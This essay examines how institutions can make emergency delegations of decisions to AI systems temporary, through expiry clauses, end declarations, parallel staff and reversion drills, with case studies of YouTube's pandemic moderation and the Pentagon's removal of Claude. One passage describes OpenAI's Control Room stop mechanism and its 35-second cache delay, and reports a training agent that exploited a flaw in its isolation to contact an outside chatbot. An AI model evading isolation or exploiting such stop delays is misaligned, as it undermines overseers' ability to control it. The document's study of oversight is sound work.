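# Designing emergency delegations to AI so that authority can be reclaimed

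## What an emergency delegation is and what taking it back requires

In an emergency delegation, an institution gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system authority to make decisions, justifying this by a crisis and intending it to be temporary. For example, a hospital might let a program assign beds during an epidemic without a doctor approving each assignment. Institutions have reason to do this because a crisis can require far more decisions than the available people can make, and software can make them in bulk.

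Authority may be harder to take back from an AI system than to hand over. While the system does the work, the people who used to do it take other jobs or lose practice, and the institution builds its procedures around the software. There are few documented cases of an AI system receiving more authority in a crisis, so most of the evidence comes from engineers' experience of manual fallback and from historians and lawyers, who have long studied the tendency of governments to keep powers they acquired in wars and depressions. Proposals for keeping an emergency delegation temporary centre on four safeguards: automatic expiry, an independent finding that the emergency has ended, people working in parallel with the system, and regular drills in which people take the work back.

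### A benefits agency in a crisis

A hypothetical benefits agency employs 250 caseworkers, who each decide 20 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Together they cover the 5,000 claims that normally arrive each day. Then a crisis raises the number to 40,000 a day. Deciding them all by hand would take 2,000 caseworkers, and the agency cannot hire and train another 1,750 in a few weeks. So it authorises an AI system to approve and refuse claims without a caseworker's signature.

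If all 250 caseworkers keep working at their usual pace, they still decide 5,000 of the 40,000 claims, or one in eight. The live human share is this fraction of real cases that people decide during the delegation. It can drop to zero if the agency moves its caseworkers to the telephones.

### What the definition leaves out

Because time is short, an emergency delegation skips much of the scrutiny that ordinary automation gets, and is justified instead by the promise that it will end. An agency that buys software to decide routine claims, after a tender and a trial, has judged the purchase on its merits and means it to last, so it needs no plan for undoing the change.

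AI advice that a person must approve also falls outside the definition, at least formally, because a caseworker makes the decision. But if the 250 caseworkers had to approve all 40,000 recommendations in a crisis, each would handle 160 a day, with three minutes per claim. Some claims need no more than that, but for the rest, the caseworkers would be signing decisions that the software had in effect already made.

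Emergency powers held by people also differ from a delegation to AI. When a parliament lends a minister the power to rule by decree, its members remain in place and still know how to legislate, and the minister can answer questions, resign or lose an election. Such powers also tend to widen what the state may do to people, whereas a delegation to an AI system can leave the rules of entitlement unchanged and alter only who applies them. The history of emergency law is therefore good evidence about how legal permissions end, but weaker evidence about whether people can resume work they have stopped doing.

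### Legal and operational authority

Legal authority is the formal permission under which the system makes decisions. Operational authority belongs to whoever or whatever actually makes them. A minister with emergency powers usually has both, but an AI system can have one without the other.

Suppose the agency's permission to use the system lapses after two years. Claims are back to 5,000 a day, but 100 of the caseworkers have left, and the remaining 150 can decide only 3,000 a day. After a month of 20 working days, 40,000 claims are waiting. A manager in that position will be tempted to let the software keep preparing decisions and have the staff confirm them. People would then have regained legal authority but not operational authority. The reverse can also happen. If caseworkers decide every claim again while the system's permission stays in force, the agency has regained operational authority,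 but a later manager could use the dormant permission without asking anyone.

Reclaiming means returning both kinds of authority to people, with the work still getting done.

### Why stopping a system is not enough

Stopping an AI system means switching it off, which does not by itself put anyone else in its place. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described a fast stop in unusual detail. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out how the company contains its most advanced models from training to public release. The measures include Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs running models across OpenAI's research computers. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's document of the same name, *Control Room*.

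凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a job. Monitoring models check the working model's reasoning and actions. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses a cache, or temporary store, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns. Control Room covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have their own procedures for taking a model down.

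The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. They don't include the time needed to notice the trouble and decide to act, which can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account from 日本時事新聞, reports that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If the benefits agency's system worked through its 40,000 claims around the clock, it would decide about 16 of them in 35 seconds and about 4,200 in two and a half hours.

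OpenAI could also leave the work undone when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. But a benefits agency that halts its system at the height of the crisis receives 35,000 more claims each day than its caseworkers can decide. After ten working days the backlog is 350,000 claims, which would take the entire staff 70 normal working days to clear even if no new claims came in. The agency also has to sort out half-finished files and reopen claims that the system wrongly refused, and its caseworkers have to explain decisions to claimants that they didn't make themselves.

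Even stopping a system can be difficult for anyone who does not control the software and the machines, as OpenAI does in its own research. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what US authorities could do about a system that had escaped the control of the company running it. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity quickly. Officials would first have to locate the hardware, and if the firms involved refused to act, they would realistically have to go to court. Even if the electricity were cut, on-site backup power might keep the system running, as it did for data centres that lost grid power in two recent events.

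A benefits agency with an ordinary contract and a system that follows instructions is in a far easier position, but one criticism that Colgan and colleagues make of current policy proposals still applies to it. They argue that the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. An agency's rules can leave a similar gap at the next step if they name the official who ends the delegation but don't settle who decides claims the next morning.

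### The ratchet effect and the case against it

Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) is the standard statement in economic history of the worry that temporary authority outlasts its reason. It argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. During each crisis, according to a summary on the economics site Econlib, the government raised taxes, started spending programmes and took on regulatory power. Afterwards it gave up much of what it had added, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, and the term now covers any powers gained in a crisis and only partly given up.

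*Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of Higgs's book, points out that he cared less about the statistical size of government than about what it can compel people to do. Headcounts can therefore miss what he was describing. According to the Independent Institute, federal employment grew from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024. That growth is modest, and it is poor evidence either way about the powers those employees hold.

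Higgs emphasized ideology and opportunists as causes of the ratchet. His later brief for the Mercatus Center, *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, divided the ratchet into phases and argued that people inside and outside government create the effect by exploiting the crisis for their own ends in each phase. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) applied the idea to the weeks after the September 11 attacks and warned that crises shift the whole trend line of government upward.

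A ratchet is stable at every position and takes moderate effort to move in one direction, as John Q (2010) pointed out on the blog Crooked Timber. Showing that a power has ratcheted therefore requires showing both that it grew and that something makes it harder to reduce than to expand.

The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the emergency orders that nearly 60 democracies issued during the Covid-19 pandemic and reported the result in Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020). Over 90 percent of the countries had written an expiry date into their orders, and virtually all of those had already extended them. This is good evidence that governments extend emergency powers readily. But the review appeared in June 2020, when the pandemic was still spreading and an extension could be reasonable, so it could not show whether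 governments would keep the powers once the danger had passed.

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, doubt that emergency powers generally ratchet. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) defends US courts' long practice of deferring to the executive in wartime. Their opponents held that constitutional rules should apply as strictly in an emergency as at any other time, partly because they believed each relaxation leaves the executive permanently stronger.

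Posner and Vermeule's main objection to the theory is that no one has identified a mechanism that lets powers rise during an emergency and then keeps them from falling. Opportunism does not obviously explain this, since officials who want more power wanted it before the crisis too, and their opponents have every reason to push back once the danger has passed. Posner and Vermeule also find the theory's assumptions about people implausible. If temporary powers reliably became permanent, the people who consent to them would have to miss this in one emergency after another, because legislators who saw it coming would demand limits or vote no.

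Executive power has grown over the long term, but Posner and Vermeule consider changes in technology and population a more plausible cause than a series of emergencies. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook possible trends in the opposite direction, such as the rise of individual rights.

Posner and Vermeule's last objection is that even a real ratchet might not be bad, because the arrangement it keeps governments from restoring may have deserved to end. They went further in *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, where they argued that emergencies have often freed governments from a status quo that had stopped working.

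It is fair to ask for a mechanism behind the ratchet, and AI delegations have a possible one that does not depend on anyone wanting power. An agency can hand over its claims to an AI in weeks, but caseworkers who no longer decide claims leave or get out of practice, and replacing them takes much longer. That difference in speed could produce a ratchet, though how large the difference is has to be measured in each institution.

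The argument about trends is harder to answer, because institutions are also adopting AI in normal times. An agency that still uses its system five years after the crisis might have bought one anyway, so continued use is weak evidence of a ratchet. It would be much stronger evidence if an agency wanted its people to resume the work and found that they could not.

### Four safeguards and four tests

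The four safeguards can be defined as follows.

- An expiry clause with affirmative renewal, also known as a sunset clause, ends the system's authority on a set date unless a named body votes or signs to continue it, so that inaction ends the power.
- An end declaration is a formal finding, by someone independent of those who use the system, that the emergency is over, and it triggers the return of authority.
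- Parallel human capacity consists of staff, tools and records that the institution keeps able to do the delegated work without the AI system.
- A reversion drill is an exercise, scheduled or by surprise, in which people take the delegated work back for a time.

Expiry clauses and end declarations affect legal authority, while parallel capacity and drills affect operational authority. Four tests determine whether any of these measures has worked.

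Delegated authority has to end on the date or at the event that the institution fixed beforehand. An extension can be justified if, for example, 40,000 claims are still arriving each day and ending the delegation would leave 35,000 of them undecided. But it is a failure if the responsible body keeps renewing the delegation out of habit long after claims have fallen to 5,000 a day, which can be decided without the AI.

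People also have to resume the work in earnest. How long they spend on a claim, whether they open the file, and how often they reach a different result from the system's are better evidence of this than the payroll. An office can employ 250 caseworkers who confirm whatever the software proposes.

Taking back an emergency power also requires preventing substitution, which is when the power continues under a different law, contract or system after its original basis has ended. For example, the agency could let the emergency permission lapse on a Friday and start using the same model on Monday under a contract for "decision support". An auditor who checked only the emergency rule would wrongly conclude that the power had been taken back.

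The remaining test is whether both claimants and the agency could bear the burden. Keeping caseworkers' skills current means paying them for work that the system could do more cheaply, and handing claims back to them may delay payments to people who need the money for rent. A safeguard that costs too much is also likely to disappear in the next round of budget cuts, perhaps before anyone has needed it.

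The agency may have good reason to leave authority with the system if it turns out to refuse fewer eligible people than the caseworkers did, or to pay within an hour where they took a week. That decision turns the emergency delegation into ordinary automation, and it should therefore come with the scrutiny that the agency skipped when time was short, including a comparison with caseworkers on the same claims and a working route of appeal.

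The safeguards are meant to prevent drift, in which the system stays because a date passed unnoticed or because nobody is left who can do the work. The system should stay only if people decide to keep it. Drift can occur even with a formal vote. If 150 caseworkers remain and 5,000 claims arrive every day, the agency's board can choose only between keeping the software and letting the backlog grow by 2,000 claims a day.

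## Two cases in which AI authority grew and was then cut back

Few institutions have given an AI system more authority in a crisis and later taken some of it back. The clearest example, apart from the machine-learning medical devices that US regulators allowed onto the market under emergency rules, is social media moderation during the Covid-19 pandemic. The US military bought the language model Claude in the ordinary way, not in response to a crisis. But reporters covered the military's removal of Claude in 2026 in detail, and the case gives some idea of how hard it is to remove an AI system from work that has come to rely on it.

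### Moderation without reviewers

Before the pandemic, machine-learning systems flagged videos that might break YouTube's content rules, and human reviewers decided whether they did. The reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), and the company used their decisions to train the systems.

In March 2020 YouTube began sending many of its reviewers home, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. It could enforce its rules only as far as the remaining reviewers could keep up, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove videos without a reviewer, knowing that some of them would have broken no rule. It chose the second option. Unlike a benefits agency with claimants waiting for money, YouTube could have left part of the work undone, so the delegation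 was less necessary than it may have seemed.

YouTube also knowingly accepted lower accuracy from the software in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

The table compares the first full quarter under the new arrangement with the quarter before. The removal figures come from Tubefilter, and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

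| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removals were 1.9 times the previous quarter's, and press reports often described them as double the usual number. But they were only 27 percent higher than in the same months of 2019, when YouTube removed nearly 9 million videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

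The appeals are more informative. Uploaders contested almost the same share of removals in both quarters, but they won twice as often in the second, which suggests that a larger share of the removals were mistakes. Some of that increase reflects YouTube's decision to remove a wider range of videos rather than the software's skill. The total number of mistakes is unknown. Restored videos made up 1.4 percent of removals, but the real error rate was probably higher because most uploaders never appealed. It was probably still well below 50 percent, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

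YouTube withheld some authority from the software by deciding not to issue strikes, penalties that can lead to a channel losing its account, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. Twitter limited itself to temporary suspensions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital civil liberties group, praised both companies for these limits in April 2020. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice As Many Videos Between April and June*, automated moderation still led to strikes against some very popular channels that September, and YouTube apologised and withdrew them.

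### Why YouTube brought its reviewers back

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was returning more of the work to people. His main reason was accuracy, because he said trained reviewers make more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He still defended the software for its speed. According to figures from Mohan reported by MyJoyOnline, more than half of the removed videos had no views, and more than 80 percent had fewer than ten. Search Engine Journal reported that from then on, software would flag videos and reviewers would decide whether to remove them.

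YouTube could bring its human reviewers back more easily than many institutions could. It had not replaced them while they were at home, and it could assign them to the most important areas as they became able to work. They had been away for about half a year, which is probably too short for most people to forget how to judge a video. YouTube also had a reason to want them back, because it needed human decisions to improve its software.

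Appeals also helped by giving the company a measure of its mistakes. When the share of appeals that succeed rises from 25 to 50 percent in one quarter, managers can see that something is wrong without waiting for an outside investigation.

Instagram gave up that measure. In the first quarter of 2020 it removed about 440,000 posts as alleged terrorist content. Users appealed about 8,100 of those removals, and the company restored some 690 posts, most of them after an appeal. In the second quarter it removed more than 380,000 such posts, recorded no appeals, and restored 70 posts. EFF took these numbers from the transparency report that Facebook, Instagram's owner, published in August 2020, and inferred that many wrongly removed posts had stayed down.

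That inference is plausible for Instagram, but Facebook's figures complicate it. Facebook restored about 199,000 pieces of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter and 533,000 in the second, and none of the second-quarter restorations followed an appeal. Restorations rose from 3 to 6 percent of removals. A platform can evidently find many of its own mistakes without appeals, but users then depend on the company choosing to look.

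### Has automated moderation become permanent?

EFF had warned in April 2020 that arrangements made in a crisis often outlast it. It asked the platforms to promise publicly that they would restore and expand human review as soon as the crisis abated. That promise would have set no date, and each company would have judged for itself when the crisis had abated. EFF also asked for counts of removed posts and suspended accounts, with the reasons. It did not ask for the share of decisions people were making, which would have shown whether a company had kept its promise.

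In July 2026 EFF concluded that its warning had come true and that automation had become "a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech online." That description of moderation in 2026 is hard to dispute, but whether the pandemic caused the change is a separate question.

EFF's history of automated moderation shows that it was already growing before 2020. In 2017, Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as fairly recent. A year later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. But flagging a post is a smaller power than removing it. YouTube's software already did much of the flagging before March 2020, and the emergency gave it more authority to remove videos, which YouTube said it would return to people in September. EFF's verdict covers identifying,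 flagging and moderating content together, so it can be true of the industry even if YouTube did restore human decisions.

Figures on human review since then are sparse, and the clearest come from TikTok in the European Union. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) lists 6,354 human moderators for the region in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a cut of 41 percent. Automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of the violating content without prior human review in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

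TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of the automated decisions later proved accurate. If both percentages apply to all of the roughly 112 million items it removed in those six months, software removed about 105 million of them, about 2.5 million by mistake. A 2.4 percent error rate may be low enough for a company to prefer software for ordinary business reasons, though TikTok calculated that rate from its own checks.

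The timing also makes the pandemic less likely to be the main cause. TikTok made these cuts after October 2024, more than four years after the first lockdowns, and they are consistent with a company saving money by using systems it considers good enough. The pandemic may still have contributed by showing managers that a platform could run with far fewer reviewers, but a 2024 staffing figure is not enough to confirm that.

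Appeal outcomes are another rough check on whether automated moderation has improved. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the EU's Digital Services Act. That is closer to YouTube's reversal rate before the pandemic (25 percent) than during it (50 percent). But the European figure covers many platforms and includes account suspensions and hidden posts as well as removals. It also mixes decisions by people with decisions by software, so it is only weak evidence of improvement.

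Data from one platform over time would be better evidence. If the share of decisions made by people fell sharply in 2020 and never recovered, the pandemic would look like the cause. If it recovered in 2021 and then declined gradually, cost and better software would be more likely explanations. But platforms did not publish comparable data for most of this period. They reported in incompatible formats, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, and the first harmonised reports under the Act did not come out until early 2026, with data starting in July 2025. Based on public information, YouTube partly reversed its emergency delegation, and the later growth of automation was probably due more to ordinary business decisions than to the pandemic.

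YouTube does poorly on the first of the four tests because its public account of the change gave no date or event that would end the software's wider authority. It does better on the second, since reviewers returned to deciding cases, though the company did not say what share of decisions they took back. The result on substitution is uncertain, because the same software kept flagging videos and nothing outside the company prevented it from widening the software's role again. The burden fell mostly on uploaders whose videos were removed by mistake. EFF acknowledges that automation has some benefit for reviewers, whose work exposes them to horrific material, often for little pay.

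### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

Claude is a language model made by Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks in late 2024. In July 2025 it announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Military staff used Claude to search and summarise large amounts of intelligence. Claude was also part of Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the software company Palantir.

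Claude's role was at least formally advisory. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used it much like a chatbot, with no connection to weapons. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes the retired admiral Mark Montgomery as saying that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day during the 2026 US war with Iran, with a human still in the loop. How much operational authority people kept at that pace depends on how closely they examined each target, which his figure does not measure.

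The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after talks failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon received six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also kept defence contractors from using its products in their military work.

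By then the department had no ready substitute on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said its leaders had realised this only a few weeks earlier. After the US raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the military might lose access in the middle of a fight. He told Hegseth, and the leadership realised how dependent it was on one supplier (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

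#### A deadline that moved

Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been August 27. A memo dated March 6 from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave senior leaders 180 days, until September 2. On April 2 she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. The Air Force did not pass on the order until May 21, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

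The laboratory asked those contractors to report by August 1 where they used Anthropic's products. That could be difficult because software companies build on one another's services, and a customer may not know which ones rely on Claude. An institution has to find a system before it can remove it, but here the search began in earnest only after the department had ordered the removal.

Davies could also allow use to continue past the deadline. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), the activity had to be critical to a national security operation and have no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

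#### Users who resisted

Anthropic challenged the ban in court, but much of the practical resistance came from Claude's users rather than from vendor lobbying. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, staff and contractors described Claude as better than the alternatives. Some were delaying its replacement because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Others did not want to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

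This was not simple disobedience, because the effort of removing Claude would have been wasted if a court struck down the ban or the two sides made peace. Some contractors considered dismantling their Claude-based systems in a way that would let them return to Claude quickly.

In the same Reuters report, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the most pessimistic estimate of how long replacement would take. He said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor spoke only of months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven because developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of its prompts and workflows.

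A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Everything around the model was slower to change, including its users' habits. Experienced users had learned which of Claude's answers to distrust, and Kahn expected that for a time they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

#### How long it took

The pessimistic estimate proved wrong, at least for the most prominent system. In March, Michael was already "pretty confident" of meeting the six-month deadline (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*), and the department had begun deploying OpenAI's models. On May 1, it signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

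On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Palantir's had moved "months ago". He gave no exact date for Maven, but if "months ago" means at least two months, Maven changed over within about four and a half months of the order. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude. Michael was responsible for the change and had reason to present it well.

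Saunders was probably thinking of the normal certification process. The Pentagon's leaders wanted this change urgently, and other companies were eager to supply the models. Without either condition, removal could well take as long as he expected.

According to the Korean news account *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean account puts the delay at about two months, but October 5 was only 39 days after the original August deadline. The whole process took a little over seven months at most.

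The legal dispute continued after the removal. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### One AI system in place of another

The Pentagon case has two limits as evidence about emergency delegations. The first is that Claude came in through ordinary contracts and security reviews. Nobody had promised to remove it when a crisis ended, so users had no reason to expect that they would have to work without it.

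The more important limit is that people did not take back the work, because the department replaced Claude mainly with models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some tasks by hand, such as querying large datasets with Microsoft Excel. This is the closest the case comes to people taking back work, and the official called the shift wasteful. The seven months therefore measure how long a determined institution needs to change its AI supplier. Returning the work to people could take much longer, since the department would have needed enough trained analysts to handle the same volume.

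If Claude's role had been an emergency delegation, its removal would have only partly passed the test of ending on a fixed date, because the Pentagon moved the deadline twice. It would have failed the test of people resuming the work and been a plain example of substitution, since the same function continued under new contracts. The Pentagon wanted AI without Anthropic's conditions, which it got, and was not trying to prevent substitution. The change required rebuilding software and reduced productivity, and some of this burden fell on staff in the middle of a war.

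Michael concluded that the military should never again depend on one AI supplier, Defense One reported in *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Having several suppliers protects an institution if one fails or withdraws, but it does nothing to keep people able to do the work. It may also weaken the case for paying people to practise, because another model is always available.

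### Which safeguards the institutions had

Leaders wanted the cutback in both cases. YouTube's managers had seen the errors, and the Pentagon's leaders had fallen out with their supplier. So neither case tests the safeguards against drift, which is the harder problem.

YouTube set no expiry date for its software's expanded authority, and nobody outside the company had the power to declare the emergency over. It did have parallel human capacity, though the pandemic had forced this arrangement on it. A large workforce remained available, and the company assigned extra resources to appeals. Its published account mentions no drill for returning decisions to human reviewers, but the reviewers had done the job every day until March 2020. A company that had relied on software for five years could not count on having reviewers with such recent practice.

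The Pentagon set a deadline only after deciding to remove Claude. If the two sides had stayed on good terms, no date would have ended the arrangement. The exemptions came closer to affirmative renewal, since a unit that wanted to keep Claude past the deadline needed Davies's approval. But the condition that no viable alternative exist gives units a reason not to prepare a fallback, because having one would disqualify them from asking to keep Claude.

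No independent body had to decide whether the need for Claude had passed; the judges considered whether the ban was lawful. The department also had no staff ready to take over Claude's share of the analysis. A drill in which the analysts worked without Claude for one day in 2025 could have shown the Pentagon's leaders how dependent they were before a supplier's question about Venezuela alarmed them.

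## How automatic expiry and renewal are designed

Two expiry clauses with the same date can restrain a power very differently, depending on who may renew the power, how often and by what majority, what evidence they see, and what happens to the work if they refuse. Such clauses are common in ordinary lawmaking. According to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), statutes that end unless the US Congress reauthorises them were a significant part of its business.

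It also matters what happens if nobody acts. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) compares the British Parliament's two procedures for ministers' orders. Under the negative procedure, an order becomes law after a set period unless either House objects. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to vote for it.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, renews one of the European Commission's powers by default. The Commission has the power to supplement parts of the Act for an initial term of five years. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the term ends, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If everyone forgets the end date, the power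 continues, as does a software contract that renews each year unless the customer cancels.

### Four models of renewal

The Roman Republic did not allow a dictator's emergency powers to be renewed. In a crisis the Senate could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator with wide military and police powers for at most six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist appointing anyone unless the danger was real. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) reports that Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and that none overstayed his term or named another dictator at the end of it. The count leaves out Sulla and Caesar, who revived the title in the first century BC and ignored the six-month limit.

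Roman politics probably helps explain that record, since consuls served for only a year and giving up power was routine. Ackerman doubts that modern states could copy the arrangement, because they rely on career politicians and would have to replace an experienced leader at the worst moment. The ban on self-appointment is easier to borrow. But a manager has less reason to hesitate before authorising an AI system than a consul had before appointing a dictator, because the dictator would outrank the consul, while the manager keeps his post and may cut his department's costs.

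An absolute limit can also end emergency powers before the crisis is over. When Ackerman wrote, Poland's president could declare an emergency for 90 days and extend it once, by 60 days, with the consent of the lower house, for a maximum of 150 days. Ackerman considered the fixed maximum a serious flaw, because a government that still faces the danger will be tempted to act outside the law.

Other powers expire unless the executive renews them. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice that it continues. The president has to sign the renewal, which records who was responsible, but he is judging the need for his own powers. Leaders can be slow to give up such powers. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle invoked the emergency article of the French constitution in response to an attempted military coup in Algeria. The article let the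 president decide how long it stayed in force, and de Gaulle kept it in force for months after the coup failed.

Requiring the legislature to vote on renewal separates the people who renew the power from those who use it, though a government with a majority can usually count on its own party's votes. Ackerman found terms of 15 days in Portugal, 90 days in Chile and a year in Israel, which the legislature could renew repeatedly. Israel required only a simple majority and had been under an official state of emergency since its founding.

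### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's proposal still requires the legislature to vote on each renewal, but the majority needed rises each time. He designed it for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a government might detain suspects without the usual evidence. The table gives his thresholds and the number of opponents who could end the emergency in a 100-member legislature if every member votes.

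| Stage | Duration | Support required | Votes against that end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One week at most, or two if the legislature is not in session | None | Not applicable |
| First approval | Two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| First renewal | Two months | 60% | 41 |
| Second renewal | Two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every later renewal | Two months each | 80% | 21 |

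The 80 percent requirement therefore takes effect six or seven months after the first approval. Ackerman expects the first vote to pass easily, because few legislators want to oppose emergency measures during a panic. Legislators who supported the measures at the start can later vote against them without seeming indifferent to the danger. A president who knows he will soon need his opponents' votes also has reason to use the powers sparingly.

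An executive with emergency powers has reason to hide whatever might embarrass him. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the chair and most of the seats on the oversight committees. The committees would have immediate access to all documents and would report to the legislature before each vote on renewing the powers. For an AI delegation, the equivalent would be a renewal vote based on figures prepared by someone other than the managers who use the system.

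A government might try to avoid the thresholds by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day with 51 percent. Ackerman prevents this in a footnote by having the required majority fall after a lapse at the same pace it rose. A government that failed to get 80 percent would therefore wait six months before a simple majority was enough again. An expiry clause for an AI system needs a similar rule against immediate reissue.

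South Africa had already adopted a simpler version. Its parliament can, by simple majority, approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it by up to three months, but every further extension requires 60 percent. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. If the threshold had been 70 percent, it would have needed 14 votes from other parties.

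On an agency board of nine, Ackerman's thresholds would require five votes, then six, seven and eight, so two members could end the delegation at the last stage. That is reasonable if the main danger is keeping a power too long, as with detention without evidence. It is harder to justify if the crisis is still at its height and two members can leave most benefit claims undecided.

### The argument for expiry

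The argument for expiry clauses has four premises: existing arrangements tend to persist through inertia, an expiry date means that a power ends unless people act to renew it, those who vote on renewal will judge it on its merits, and the institution can cope with a lapse if they refuse.

Inertia protects open-ended powers. Germany's constitution requires a two-thirds majority to declare a "state of defence", its regime for an armed attack. Once declared, it continues until both houses vote to end it, so its opponents have to assemble a majority. But much of the inertia behind an AI system comes from sources other than the law. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary law as a kind of nudge, which can work because a short-lived rule may leave lasting habits. This is useful when the habit is a good one, but it is a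 problem if caseworkers who have spent a year confirming what the software proposes go on doing so after the permission lapses.

Expiry reverses the legal default, so a measure ends unless someone renews it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US officials issued many temporary waivers and orders that would give way to the earlier rules without a repeal (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Yet temporary measures can also become hard to end. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, grew in scope and size, and became extremely difficult to repeal. An AI supplier and the managers who depend on its system could likewise get better at defending the delegation with each renewal.

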